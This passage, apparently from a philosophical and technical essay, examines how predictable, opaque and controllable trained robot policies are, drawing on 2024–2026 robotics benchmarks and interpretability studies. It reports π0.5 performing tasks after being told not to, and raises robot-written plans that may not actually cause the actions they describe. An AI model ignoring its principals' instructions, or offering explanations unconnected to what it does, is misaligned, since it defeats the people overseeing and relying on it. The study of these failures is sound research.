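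Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimated these exponents for trained controllers. They trained three policies for each combination of seven simulated tasks and three reinforcement learning algorithms, which were among the best available at the time. In the three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the algorithms produced stable motion and the third, Dreamer V3, produced mildly chaotic motion. In the four complex tasks, which involved a two-legged walker and a running "cheetah", all three algorithms produced chaotic motion.

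The exponents for Dreamer V3 ranged from 0.015, for swinging up a pole, to 0.169, for a walker that only had to stand. At these rates, the starting error above would reach the tolerance after about 460 and 41 steps, respectively. In a demonstration with another algorithm, Young and Pugeault changed the initial angle of the walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees, and the runs had clearly separated after about 50 steps.

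A robot can move chaotically and still do its job. The standing walkers had the largest exponent, yet they earned an average of 973 out of a possible 1,000 points. An engineer could be confident that they would stay on their feet, even if she could not predict how they would shift their weight ten seconds later. She could be less confident about the worst case, because in the complex tasks the rewards were chaotic as well, and a tiny change at the start could turn a good run into a poor one.

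Young and Pugeault compared the trained policies only with a passive controller that took no actions. The passive controller's exponent was zero in every task, so the trained policies did make the motion chaotic. But the passive controller did not make the robot walk, and the study did not test a hand-written walking controller, which might also have been chaotic. The study therefore does not show that learning makes robots less predictable than hand design does.

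Engineers can influence how chaotic a trained robot is. Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training objective for policies whose predicted futures spread far apart. The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks, although it remained positive in six. For the standing walker it fell from 0.169 to 0.065, which extends the 41 steps to about 106, and the average score dropped by only about 11 points. A company that sells a chaotic robot therefore cannot simply treat the chaos as unavoidable, since it may have been able to train the robot to move more steadily.

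Chaos also makes accidents harder to reproduce. A copy of a frozen policy on the manufacturer's bench is certain to repeat what the original did only if it receives exactly the same inputs, which is hard to arrange in a chaotic loop. If the log rounds the robot's joint positions to the nearest tenth of a degree, a rerun may soon diverge from the original run, and the manufacturer may truthfully report that it could not reproduce the fault.

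### Why averages can survive chaos

Repeatedly applying the formula 4x(1 − x) produces values that are impossible to predict for long, but their long-run frequencies are very regular. If a robot turns left whenever x is below 0.1, it will turn left about 20% of the time in the long run from almost any starting value.

Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, build on this contrast. They were looking for better training methods rather than studying the predictability of robots, but their theorems compare the two kinds of prediction directly. The first theorem concerns two runs that start close together. If each step stretches the gap between them enough, the maximum difference between their total rewards grows exponentially with the length of the run. The second concerns the spread of rewards that a robot might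 earn from each starting point. Under certain assumptions, the distance between the two spreads stays within a fixed multiple of the distance between the starting points, however long the run.

The theorem's key assumption is that two nearby states lead to similar spreads of possible next states. Rudd-Jones and colleagues argue that this usually holds in practice because real systems are noisy. The assumption fails in a chaotic system that is perfectly observed and has no noise. Adding noise does not guarantee that it holds, because giving two robots the same random jolts does not bring them closer together on average, and the distance between two spreads is never smaller than the distance between their averages. The theorem therefore applies to fewer systems than the paper suggests.

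Mathematicians have known since the 1970s that many chaotic systems have stable long-run averages, so the general point does not depend on the theorem. There are exceptions, and Rudd-Jones and colleagues mention bifurcations, points at which a slight change in a system's settings changes its behaviour entirely. A little wear in a joint might push a robot past such a point, and its old averages would no longer hold. The group's experiments used simple mathematical systems, such as a swimmer in a simulated current, not robots.

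### Errors in imitation

Reinforcement learning lets a policy train in the control loop it will later run, whereas a policy trained only by imitation learns from situations that a skilled person reached. A small mistake may take the imitation-trained policy into a situation the person never reached, where it has no example to follow and may make a bigger mistake.

The effect of small errors depends on how they combine. Suppose a robot arm goes wrong by one millimetre at each step. If the errors add up, the arm is at most ten centimetres off after 100 steps. If instead every error grows by 10% per step, the first millimetre alone grows to almost 14 metres over the same 100 steps, unless the arm hits something first.

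Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it. The expert acts smoothly and without randomness. For some of these systems, any smooth imitator without randomness makes errors in use that are larger than its errors on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. The same holds if the imitator adds random noise that does not depend on the situation. The result applies to any training algorithm that learns only from the demonstrations.

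The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The demonstrations do not contain enough information to tell which system the learner is controlling. A learner that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not be imitating either expert. A learner that imitates well risks applying one expert's corrections to the other's system, where every correction makes things worse.

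In a simulation of such a system, ordinary imitation did badly. Sending random commands, or no commands at all, caused larger errors at first, but these errors did not build up, and both methods eventually did better than all the trained policies.

This result concerns the worst case, and Simchowitz and colleagues describe three ways to avoid it. The first is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time before taking a new observation. The second is a diffusion policy, which produces an action by starting from random noise and refining it in steps. In their simulation, a diffusion policy did better than ordinary imitation, and chunks of four or eight actions improved it further. The third is to collect demonstrations that are spread widely enough to include some recovery from small errors. If the system is unstable when left alone, no method that has only demonstrations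 can avoid exponential growth of error in the worst case, but well-spread demonstrations can still help if the expert keeps the system stable.

Many vision-language-action models already predict actions in chunks or generate them by refining noise, so the theorem gives no reason to expect every robot trained by imitation to behave erratically. It shows only that an engineer cannot infer how a robot will behave from how closely its policy matches recorded demonstrations, and has to run the robot to find out. Two policies with equally small errors on the recordings may behave very differently once each policy's mistakes affect the situations it faces next.

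### When conditions change

Because of the closed loop, the only remaining way to predict the robot's behaviour is to run it many times and count how often each outcome occurs. The counts are a good guide to later runs under the same conditions. Distribution shift, a difference between the situations seen in training and those met in use, makes the counts unreliable, and the situations met in use can also differ from those in the tests.

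A change in operating conditions can greatly raise a robot's collision rate even when the robot itself hasn't changed. Suppose a corridor robot hits something on 0.1% of its trips over ordinary floors but on 20% of its trips over very shiny ones. If shiny floors made up one test trip in a thousand, the overall collision rate in the tests was about 0.12%. In a new hospital where 30% of trips cross a shiny floor, it will be about 6%, or fifty times as high. If the engineers had recorded results for the two kinds of floor separately, they could have measured the hospital's floors and calculated the 6% in advance. If nobody had thought of floors as a relevant difference, they would have had only the overall rate of 0.12% to go on.

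Researchers have measured such effects in several 2026 studies of vision-language-action models. All of them use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects, for example putting a bowl on a plate.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 40 LIBERO tasks. Each model completed 200 runs without any disturbance and another 13,200 with one of 22 kinds of disturbance, each applied at three strengths. Some disturbances affected the camera images, such as blur or an object blocking part of the view. Others changed the wording of the instruction, the robot's measurements of its own position, the commands sent to the motors, or the objects on the table. The goal of each task stayed the same.

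| Model | Success without disturbance (%) | Average success with disturbances (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 |

CogACT and AVA-VLA differed by only two successes out of 200 in the undisturbed runs, but with disturbances CogACT succeeded about 58% of the time and AVA-VLA about 50%. A buyer with only the undisturbed results would have no reason to prefer either.

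The averages hide larger differences. When the researchers added one irrelevant clause to the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% of its usual success rate and AVA-VLA 1.6%, while the other five models kept 60% or more. This is especially odd for OpenVLA-OFT, since *When Vision Overrides Language* found that it did well on a standard set of simulated tasks with no instruction at all. Motion blur reduced UniVLA to 2.3% of its usual success rate, averaged over the three strengths, but TBD-VLA kept about 68% even at the strongest setting. An engineer could have predicted little about the effect of blur on one model from its effect on another.

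*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in six systems, two of which also use a learned model of how a scene will develop. On the standard tasks, their average success rates were between 96.5% and 98.1%. Changes to conditions such as the camera angle, lighting and object layout lowered the rates to between 70.7% and 85.3%. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning lowered them to between 51.2% and 82.2%. Only three of the six systems met the study's requirements for a strict comparison, but the differences among those three were almost as large.

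Performance on the standard tasks did not predict which systems would cope best with changes to the scene. The rank correlation between the two scores was −0.37, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation between coping with changes to the scene and coping with new wording was close to zero. With six systems, these figures are only descriptive, but they provide no evidence that a good score on one test indicates general reliability.

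Wang and colleagues also ran every test three times with different random starting conditions, and the results are the best evidence in these studies that statistical prediction works. Across the three runs, the standard deviation of a system's average success rate was at most 0.65 percentage points on the standard tasks and 0.52 points on the changed scenes. Someone who knew one run's average could therefore predict the next run's to within a point or two in either setting. But using a system's success rate on the standard tasks to predict its rate on the changed scenes would have produced an error of 11 to 26 points, depending on the system.

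Higham and colleagues found that two models with similar success rates can differ in how much a robot's motion changes when its camera is shifted. With the shifted camera, π0.5 and VLANeXt succeeded about equally often on one group of tasks, at 69.7% and 68.0%. But the successful runs of π0.5 typically took 22.5% longer than with the normal camera, and its gripper moved 37.8% more. For VLANeXt, the increases were 4.2% and 2.5%. The shift also made the successful runs of both models vary more in length.

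A controller can also become less reliable when its own timing changes, even if its surroundings stay the same. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined models in which a large, slow network interprets the scene while a smaller, faster one issues commands. One policy succeeded in 97.5% of runs when the scene information was refreshed every 0.2 seconds, as in its training. On the same tasks and scenes, its success rate fell to 82.9% with a refresh every second and 61.4% with one every two seconds. A company could cause such a drop by fitting a cheaper, slower computer.

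Training on delayed information brought the success rate with a two-second delay back up to 91.8%, and further changes to the training raised it to 95.5%. The researchers work for the carmaker Leapmotor and tested their own method, using 500 runs for each figure, so the exact numbers need independent confirmation. But the size of the recovery suggests that a change does far less harm if engineers anticipated it and included it in training.

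### From simulators to real robots

All these success rates, and the exponents that Young and Pugeault measured, come from simulators. The percentages also depend heavily on which disturbances the researchers chose and how strong they made them. The model π0.5 kept only about 77% of its usual success rate when Chen and colleagues varied the brightness, but it succeeded in nearly 97% of runs when Wang and colleagues varied the lighting. Chen and colleagues also gave all 22 disturbances equal weight in their averages, although in a real hospital or factory some would occur more often than others. For these reasons, a rate of 58% in such a test does not predict how often a robot would succeed in a real workplace.

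Results from real robots would be more convincing, but they are expensive to collect. Chen and colleagues leave real robots to future work, as do Higham and colleagues. Wang and colleagues warn that their scores must not be used to justify unsupervised use, because the scores leave out how hard a robot hits things and how close people are. Yang and colleagues include real robots, with seven tasks on four platforms and 50 trials per task. Running 50 trials is a lot of work, because people have to reset the table each time, but it still gives only a rough estimate of how often a robot succeeds. If a robot succeeds in 45 of 50 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anything from 78% to 97%. With so few trials, differences like the one between CogACT and AVA-VLA would be hard to detect, and an accident that happens once in a thousand trials would almost certainly not occur.

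The simulated studies are therefore better evidence that the pattern exists than of how large it is. Models that perform equally well under familiar conditions can perform very differently under unfamiliar ones, which are common in real buildings.

### What engineers can still predict

The table sets out what each finding means for the two kinds of prediction.

| Finding | Predicting a single action | Predicting how often an outcome occurs |
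|---|---|---|
| Engineers see only a sample of situations | Never certain for a new situation | Works for outcomes common enough to appear in tests |
| The motion is chaotic | Works for a short time only | Usually works, though the worst case stays uncertain |
| Imitation errors grow | Unreliable | Fails from recorded demonstrations, works from trial runs |
| Conditions change in ways the engineers tested | Unreliable | Works |
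| Conditions change in ways nobody tested | Unreliable | Fails |

Matthias is right that nobody can predict every action of a trained robot. Chaos is a stronger reason for this than any he gave, because it applies to frozen policies and even to programs that anyone can read. But most failure rates remain predictable, so chaos supports his argument only if he is also right to dismiss statistics. Untested conditions support it better, because the company may not know even the failure rate under them, and the two hundred injuries it expects could turn out to be two thousand.

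As Matthias argued, when a controller keeps learning in operation, its test results can go out of date even if the building stays the same. They may still be a fair guide if someone checks that the policy has changed little.

Hand-written controllers can also fail in unexpected conditions. A robot with a one-metre stop rule may not detect a glass door, and none of the 2026 tests included a hand-written controller for comparison. But an engineer can often see from a written rule which conditions matter to it. The stop rule depends on measured distance, so she can ask what might distort the measurement and ignore how instructions are worded. Nobody could have predicted from the other models' results, or from a 92.5% success rate, that a single irrelevant clause in an instruction would stop OpenVLA-OFT from working.

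Engineers can respond by testing more conditions, by using test results to put an upper limit on a failure rate, or by fitting detectors that flag unfamiliar situations. They can also expect performance to drop in new conditions. All seven models in one study and all six systems in the other did worse on average once conditions changed, by at least 34 points in the first and 11 in the second. A company that sends a trained robot into a kind of building where it has never tested one may not know how the robot will fail or how often, but it does know that the robot will probably perform worse than it did in tests.

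## What opacity hides, and whether responsibility requires an explanation

A company that sends a robot into a new kind of building would like to know what will cause trouble there. If a programmer wrote the robot's controller, an engineer can look in the program. If the controller was trained, she can still print every parameter and, in principle, repeat by hand every multiplication that turned a camera image into a motor command. But the file doesn't give her an account of the computation that is short enough to understand and that she could use to predict what the robot will do elsewhere.

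### What a complete file leaves out

The file does not show which features of a scene drive an action. Suppose a tiny network for the corridor robot receives two facts: *p* is 1 if a person is ahead, and *d* is 1 if a door is open. It computes two intermediate numbers and then a speed *v*:

h₁ = *p* + *d*, h₂ = *p* − *d*, *v* = 1 − (h₁ + h₂) ÷ 2.

Both intermediate numbers change when a door opens, but the changes cancel out, leaving *v* = 1 − *p*. The robot stops for people, and doors make no difference. An engineer who studied the intermediate numbers one at a time would wrongly conclude that doors matter. She can correct the mistake here by doing the algebra, but no one knows how to simplify a network with billions of parameters in this way.

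Ratti, following Humphreys, calls such representations distributed, because many units help represent each feature and each unit helps represent many features. In most scientific models, by contrast, a variable stands for one thing. A psychiatrist who picks out cortical thickness from a brain scan knows what that variable means, but a network that constructs its own variables from the same scan may use quantities that psychiatry has no name for.

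As Matthias pointed out, an engineer also cannot find out what a network never learned by inspecting its file. A rule about glass doors, for example, would have no particular place in the file. The network may instead have learned something that merely accompanied the right answer. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina imagines a program that tells wolves from wolf-like dogs with a high success rate, but does so by relying on snow, which was in all its training photographs of wolves.

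Finally, engineers cannot tell from the file why training produced this policy and not another. They know the update rule, and if they kept the data they can replay the training step by step, but the replay would end at the same parameters without showing what in the data mattered. For example, the *TASC* policies differed because of their random starting points, but knowing this does not explain how the starting point led some of them to freeze in an empty hall.

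### Whether the opacity is essential

Humphreys called a process essentially opaque to someone if her nature makes it impossible for her to know all of its epistemically relevant elements. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take "impossible" to mean beyond ordinary human limits of time and mental capacity. It cannot mean logically impossible, since there is no contradiction in a person checking every step of a long computation. To know the elements of a process, a person must have access to each step and be able to check them all in the time she has.

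By that standard, large robot policies are essentially opaque to everyone. The vision-language-action model π0.5 has about 3 billion parameters, and reading them at one per second without a break would take 95 years. But a long weather simulation is opaque by the same standard, and Durán and Formanek allow for shortcuts. Someone who understands a half-adder, a small circuit that adds two binary digits, can accept its result without tracing its steps each time. Likewise, the engineer who has done the algebra for the tiny network can ignore h₁ and h₂ from then on. Whether a neural network must stay opaque therefore depends on whether people can find reliable summaries of its parts.

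Humphreys thought that some of a network's representations might be permanently unknowable to people. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, go further and call virtually all systems trained on large datasets opaque both in practice and in principle. Their main reason is that training can set part of the program without anyone overseeing it or knowing which parts came from people and which from data. This shows that people often don't know, but not that they can't find out. They also mention systems that rewrite their programs during operation, so that nobody can be certain afterwards which version was running. This is a problem for systems that learn during operation but not for frozen policies, and a company could reduce it by saving a copy of the parameters after every change.

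### Looking inside robot policies

Since 2025, several groups have looked for such summaries in vision-language-action models. They pick an internal feature that seems to stand for something, alter it, and see whether the robot's behaviour changes.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used the fact that these models start out as language models. One step in each layer of the network adds up fixed lists of numbers *w*, each multiplied by a weight *f* that depends on the layer's input *x*:

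output = f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + f₃(x)w₃ + …

The researchers could translate each list into the words it makes most probable. They picked out lists whose words concerned slowness, for example, and held their weights at a fixed value while the model ran. In ten simulated tasks with OpenVLA, the arm moved about 28% further on average when they turned up the "fast" lists than when they turned up the "slow" ones.

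On a real arm running another model, π0-FAST, the arm carried a toy penguin lower with "low" turned up than in any other condition, but "high" made little difference. In the speed test, the arm carried out only the unaltered model's commands, and the researchers calculated what the altered model would have commanded. Turning up "slow" produced commands for slower movements, while the results for "fast" resembled those of the unaltered model. This test did not show how the altered model would behave when its own commands moved the arm. Häon and colleagues also warn that one group of lists can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a list may have a different effect in another task or model.

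Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) made a more drastic change in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*. They recorded a policy's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes, while it performed one task. Then they replaced its activations with the recorded ones while it was looking at a different scene with a different instruction. In 1,968 such episodes, π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task 99.6% of the time. The rate was much lower for two other models, GR00T N1.5 (57.0%) and SmolVLA (52.1%). These rates exclude moments when the two tasks called for nearly the same motion. For another model, X-VLA, such moments made up 60% of the total.

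They repeated the test on a real arm running π0.5, with one task of stacking blocks and another of putting a soft toy in a bowl.

| What the researchers inserted | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Activations from the other task | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| Nothing | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random numbers of the same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

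They then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. With the recorded activations inserted, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, even when there was nothing there to grasp. Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy runs "coordinate-bound" motor programs, and that this can explain why such models fail when objects move slightly. The trials support the first conclusion well for the inserted activations, but the second needs more evidence, because without the insertion the same arm went to the object's new position. A policy normally computes new activations from the camera image, and in this test those activations evidently reflected the move.

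The same study shows that finding a feature in a network is not enough to show that it drives the robot's actions. A simple program could use each language-using model's late activations to identify the kind of instruction the model had received, with over 99% accuracy. Yet the instruction often had little effect on what the robot did. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

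Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, looked for the layers where instructions have an effect. They altered the instructions for 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations, then estimated how much each layer contributed to the change in the predicted motion. Swapping "left" for "right" strongly affected both of their models, while naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little effect. The exact method restores the original activations one layer at a time, which is slow. A faster approximation agreed closely with it for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so a tool that works on one robot's policy may mislead an engineer about another's. Wulff and Cangelosi add that their results show where language influences the action, not whether the model interprets it correctly.

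Engineers already use such methods. Grant and colleagues list other groups that have changed which object π0.5 picks up with a real robot arm, and *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations* (2025) proposes retraining only the parts of a model that matter for a new task.

A full summary of a policy is still a long way off. Grant and colleagues trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders, which are networks that redescribe activations in terms of a small number of active features. One kind averaged the activations of the policy π0.5 over the 50 steps of a planned movement, and its description captured more than 95% of the variation in those averages. But when the researchers ran the robot on the description instead of the original activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The robot needed information that the description had missed or the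 averaging had removed. An accident investigator who relied on such a description could give a plausible account of the policy that left out the cause of the accident.

These experiments count against the most pessimistic reading of Humphreys, since some of what they found inside the networks, such as slowness and position, is familiar to people. They do not show that everything in a policy will be familiar.

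### What a robot writes before it acts

Some models that control robots write out a plan before the robot moves. The plan might say that the cup is behind the bowl, so the robot will move the bowl first. This looks like the explanation an injured person would want, and people can read it without special tools.

Whether the robot's written plan explains its action is a causal question, and it can be tested in the same way as an internal feature. A tester can keep the camera image the same, change the plan to say that the cup is in front, and watch the arm. If the arm still moves the bowl, the plan did not cause the action, however sensible it sounded. If the arm reaches for the cup, the plan was part of the cause, though the test doesn't show why the model wrote the original plan.

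The three interpretability studies above altered instructions and activations, not plans that a robot had written for itself, so they leave the question open. But if a policy's activations can encode an instruction that has little effect on its actions, the same could be true of a plan it has written. A company that offers such a plan as the explanation of an accident should first show that changing the plan changes what the robot does.

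### Reasons and records

If engineers can explain a trained robot's actions only in part, can anyone responsibly rely on it? Babushkina considers this from the position of a person about to make a decision, before there is any harm to blame anyone for. In her example, you will take an animal home to your family if it is a dog, but you cannot see it and have only a program's estimate of how likely it is to be a dog. She argues that deciding responsibly requires evaluating your reasons for acting, which she analyses in terms of reasons to believe what the program reports. She does not think that using AI excuses anyone. Users are still free and can usually get more information, so they may be to blame for letting their own grasp of the situation weaken.

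Durán and Formanek think that people can be justified in relying on a process they cannot inspect. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made today's good cup, tomorrow's is more likely to be good than if today's had been a lucky product of a bad machine. Durán and Formanek's version, computational reliabilism, applies this to computer simulations, and they expect much of it to extend to other uses of computers. Evidence of reliability can come from four sources:

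- **Verification and validation:** checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world.
- **Robustness analysis:** checking whether many different models give the same result.
- **Track record:** the history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- **Expert knowledge**, which they consider a weak source by itself.

Unlike Goldman, they require people to be able to say why they trust these checks. They admit they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

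The two views differ less than they seem to, because a good record is itself a reason for belief. A hospital manager who has read how and on which wards the supplier tested the robot has evaluated such a reason. She still has no reason specific to the robot's next action, just as Goldman's coffee drinker has none specific to his next cup.

Computational reliabilism is also a theory of when beliefs are justified, so it does not by itself establish who is responsible. If the manager was justified in believing that the robot was safe, she is probably not to blame for using it, though on Kiener's account she may still have to answer for the harm by explaining her own conduct. But an injured visitor may also ask why the robot stopped for the man in front and not for her, and she cannot learn that from its collision rate.

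Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, suggests that a causal explanation would do. He counts a system as opaque to someone to the extent that she cannot grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Roughly, one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving other causes alone, changes the second or its chance of happening. A person can understand in this sense that a knob controls the volume without knowing anything about the electronics. An engineer could repeat the visitor's approach many times with coats of different colours. If the robot nearly always stops for pale coats and often fails to stop for dark ones, she has a causal explanation without reading any of the parameters.

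Vaassen also argues that people can be owed such explanations even when a system is reliable and fair. A job applicant who does not know what counts in the decision cannot prepare for it, so opacity leaves her less able to shape her own life. The argument applies quite well to a care home resident such as Tom, who depends on a lifting robot every day and could protect himself if he knew which requests it handles badly. Opacity matters less to a visitor who meets the corridor robot once, for five seconds.

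Ratti's account of science helps to show when an explanation is needed. He adapts a theory of human control over weapons and says that scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it responds to standards they accept and at least one of them can understand how it works in terms of those standards. Opacity reduces this control for some purposes but not others. In cancer research, a large network cannot explain how a tumour develops, because nobody can match its parts to biological processes. It can still sort tumours into types, since researchers can compare its classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also choose the data and decide whether a missed tumour is worse than a false alarm.

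In the same way, a hospital can check how often the corridor robot hits people without inspecting its network. Ratti adds that scientists who adopt machine learning may come to favour goals that suit the tool, such as prediction rather than explanation. A hospital could likewise get used to asking only how often its robots hurt people, because its supplier can answer that question.

### Where a record stops

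According to computational reliabilism, a process that was reliable in one situation will very likely be reliable in "a similar situation", but for a trained controller it is hard to know which situations are similar.

Babushkina's wolf program shows the difficulty. Suppose it was tested on 1,000 photographs, 500 of wolves and 500 of dogs, and that all the wolves but only 20 of the dogs were standing in snow. A program that answers "wolf" whenever it finds snow gets 980 right, or 98%. Suppose an animal shelter then uses it in summer on 100 animals, 10 of which are wolves. There is no snow, so the program labels every animal a dog. It is still right 90% of the time, but the shelter could offer all ten wolves to families as pets.

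The shelter's staff would have thought the two situations similar, since both involve photographs of wolves and dogs. They would have to know that the program relies on snow to see the difference that matters. A record therefore doesn't remove all need for insight, because someone has to know enough about what drives the outputs to judge how far the record extends. She can learn this by testing many variations, as the robot studies did with lighting, wording and camera angles, but she can vary only what she thinks of. Looking inside the network may suggest further variations. An engineer who learns that the activations of π0.5 carry fixed positions has a good reason to test it with the objects moved.

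Two of Durán and Formanek's sources of reliability also give less reason to trust robots than simulations. Verification compares a program with the equations it is supposed to solve, but no equation specifies the right way to pass a nurse in a corridor. For a robot, verification can show that the computer runs the network correctly, but not that the network controls the robot well. Robustness analysis is convincing when very different models agree, but policies trained on the same demonstrations may agree only because they all learned the same shortcut. The remaining evidence is mainly validation and the track record, both of which are gathered in particular places. A hospital where the robot has a good record on the surgical wards is justified in relying on it there, but needs new tests for the dementia ward.

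### Comparing robots with people

One reply to worries about opacity is that people are opaque too. Vaassen reports that Zerilli and colleagues make this point about judges and committees, whom people rely on without knowing how their brains work. When a committee rejects a job applicant, it may say that her references were unconvincing, and nobody asks what its members' neurons were doing. Nobody asks this of a hospital porter who bumps into a visitor with a cart, either. By this reasoning, demanding a full account of a network's workings would hold machines to a higher standard than people.

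The argument succeeds against anyone who demands an explanation of every parameter. It is weaker against a demand for ordinary reasons, because the porter can say that he was looking at his phone. He may be wrong about himself, but others can question him, and he can promise to put the phone away. His explanation works because it refers to beliefs and aims, and Vaassen notes that many philosophers deny that present AI systems have any. Vaassen also mentions that Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard for people and machines.

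People also know a lot about one another without looking inside anyone's head. A porter who avoids visitors in the morning will avoid them in the afternoon, and if someone tells him not to move a bed, he won't take this as a request to move it. Other people can rely on this because they are built much like him and have lived similar lives. They can't use that similarity to predict a policy that carries out a task after an instruction not to, or that stops working because of an irrelevant clause. If 10,000 robots run the same frozen policy, they also all have the same bad habits, whereas a porter's are limited to him.

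Robots are much less opaque than people in one respect, because engineers can copy a robot's policy, run it a thousand times on the same image and change one internal number at a time. Nobody could do this with a human porter. A company that could study its robots this way but doesn't can't excuse itself by saying that human brains are opaque too.

Wood and Rebera instead compare the operator to a skilled animal handler, who can't explain a dog's brain either but picks up subtle cues to what it is about to do. They think operators can get to know an opaque system in this way, including the signs that it is near the limit of what it can do. This may work for someone who uses the same robot every day, but her sense of it comes from the conditions she has seen, so it has the same limits as any other record. It also goes out of date if the company installs a new version of the policy.

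### When nobody checks the output

Wood and Rebera argue that opacity does more damage when a system acts on its output without a person checking it first. Suppose security services use an opaque program to flag possible threats, and it flags an unarmed man. If the program only makes recommendations, an officer sees on the video that the man has no weapon and does nothing. If the same program is part of an autonomous weapon, the weapon may attack him. The people who deployed it could not easily have ruled this out in advance, because they did not know which mistakes the program might make or, therefore, what limits to set. The weapon may also be out of radio range, so that nobody can call off the attack.

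The officer helps in this example because she can check the output against the video. In Babushkina's example a person also makes the final decision, but she has only the program's estimate to go on, and she still brings the wolf home. Wood and Rebera acknowledge part of this problem when they note that a human supervisor may understand too little, react too slowly or defer to the machine. Having a person review the output before it is acted on reduces the danger of opacity only if she has independent evidence and the time to use it.

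They conclude that people should exercise much of their judgment before the system starts. Other things being equal, people should not use an opaque system by default. No one should deploy it without understanding roughly what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be, and someone with a limited understanding should restrict where and for how long it operates. They also treat judgment as a resource that runs out. A military commander who faces more threats than she can assess may do better by handing some tasks to an opaque system than by deciding everything herself while exhausted. A ward sister with forty patients and six robots might reason the same way.

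Their advice to prefer "deterministic" systems is less helpful. A frozen policy without built-in randomness is deterministic, since the same inputs always produce the same command, but it can still be completely opaque. They presumably want a system whose rules someone can read.

The corridor robot is like the weapon in this comparison, although much less is at stake. It issues 20 commands a second, too many for a nurse to review even if she understood each one. The people responsible for it have to use their judgment on where it may drive, how fast it may go and what will make it stop.

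## Human control without prediction of every action

Before a robot sets off, people decide where it may drive and what will make it stop, and they are usually somewhere else when it meets a visitor. Matthias would not call this control, because none of them can predict what the robot will do at that moment. Other philosophers think people can design control into a system in advance, and engineers have ways to keep a machine within limits without predicting its next command.

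### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should stay in control of lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of such control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two necessary conditions for it, intended for civilian robots as well.

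Some writers argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough for human control. Someone whose job is to push a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every decision but has no information that would let her decide differently. Someone with the information may still be unable to react well under pressure, or may be wrong about what the machine can do.

Like Matthias, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of control, but they reach a different conclusion. In that theory, a person controls an action if it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and that she has accepted as her own. She need not be able to predict the result. For example, if she knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin, she has to answer for the outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot and the people around it as one large decision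 process, and they adapt both requirements to it.

The first condition is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge helps explain this. Suppose you see Federer win a Wimbledon final on television and conclude that he is this year's champion. In fact, rain has stopped play and the channel is showing last year's final. He then wins this year's too. Your belief turns out to be true, but you didn't know it, because you would have believed it even if he had lost. Similarly, a robot that stops for a visitor only because she is standing on a dark mat has not tracked her. To do so, it would also have to stop for her on other floors and in other clothes, and drive on when only the mat was there.

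A probabilistic system can still meet the tracking condition if it responds reliably enough for its purpose. Tracking therefore requires at most statistical prediction, and an engineer can test for it by changing one thing at a time and counting how often the system responds as it should.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case where the condition fails because these two kinds of understanding belong to different people. The programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's business, and the commander accepts responsibility for its use but overestimates what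 it can do.

### Applying the conditions to a delivery robot

For the corridor robot, the relevant reasons include not hitting anyone, delivering medicine on time and making way for a patient on her way to surgery. The reasons of the hospital, the designers or the lawmakers can count, as well as those of the nurse who sends the robot.

A robot with the one-metre rule tracks only some of these reasons. It stops for anything in range, but it doesn't distinguish an emergency team from an abandoned laundry cart. A trained policy that learned to make way for the team might track more of what the hospital cares about than the readable rule does, but a trained policy might also track less. When π0.5 did the tasks that Grant and colleagues had told it not to do, it failed to track their instructions, however skilfully it moved.

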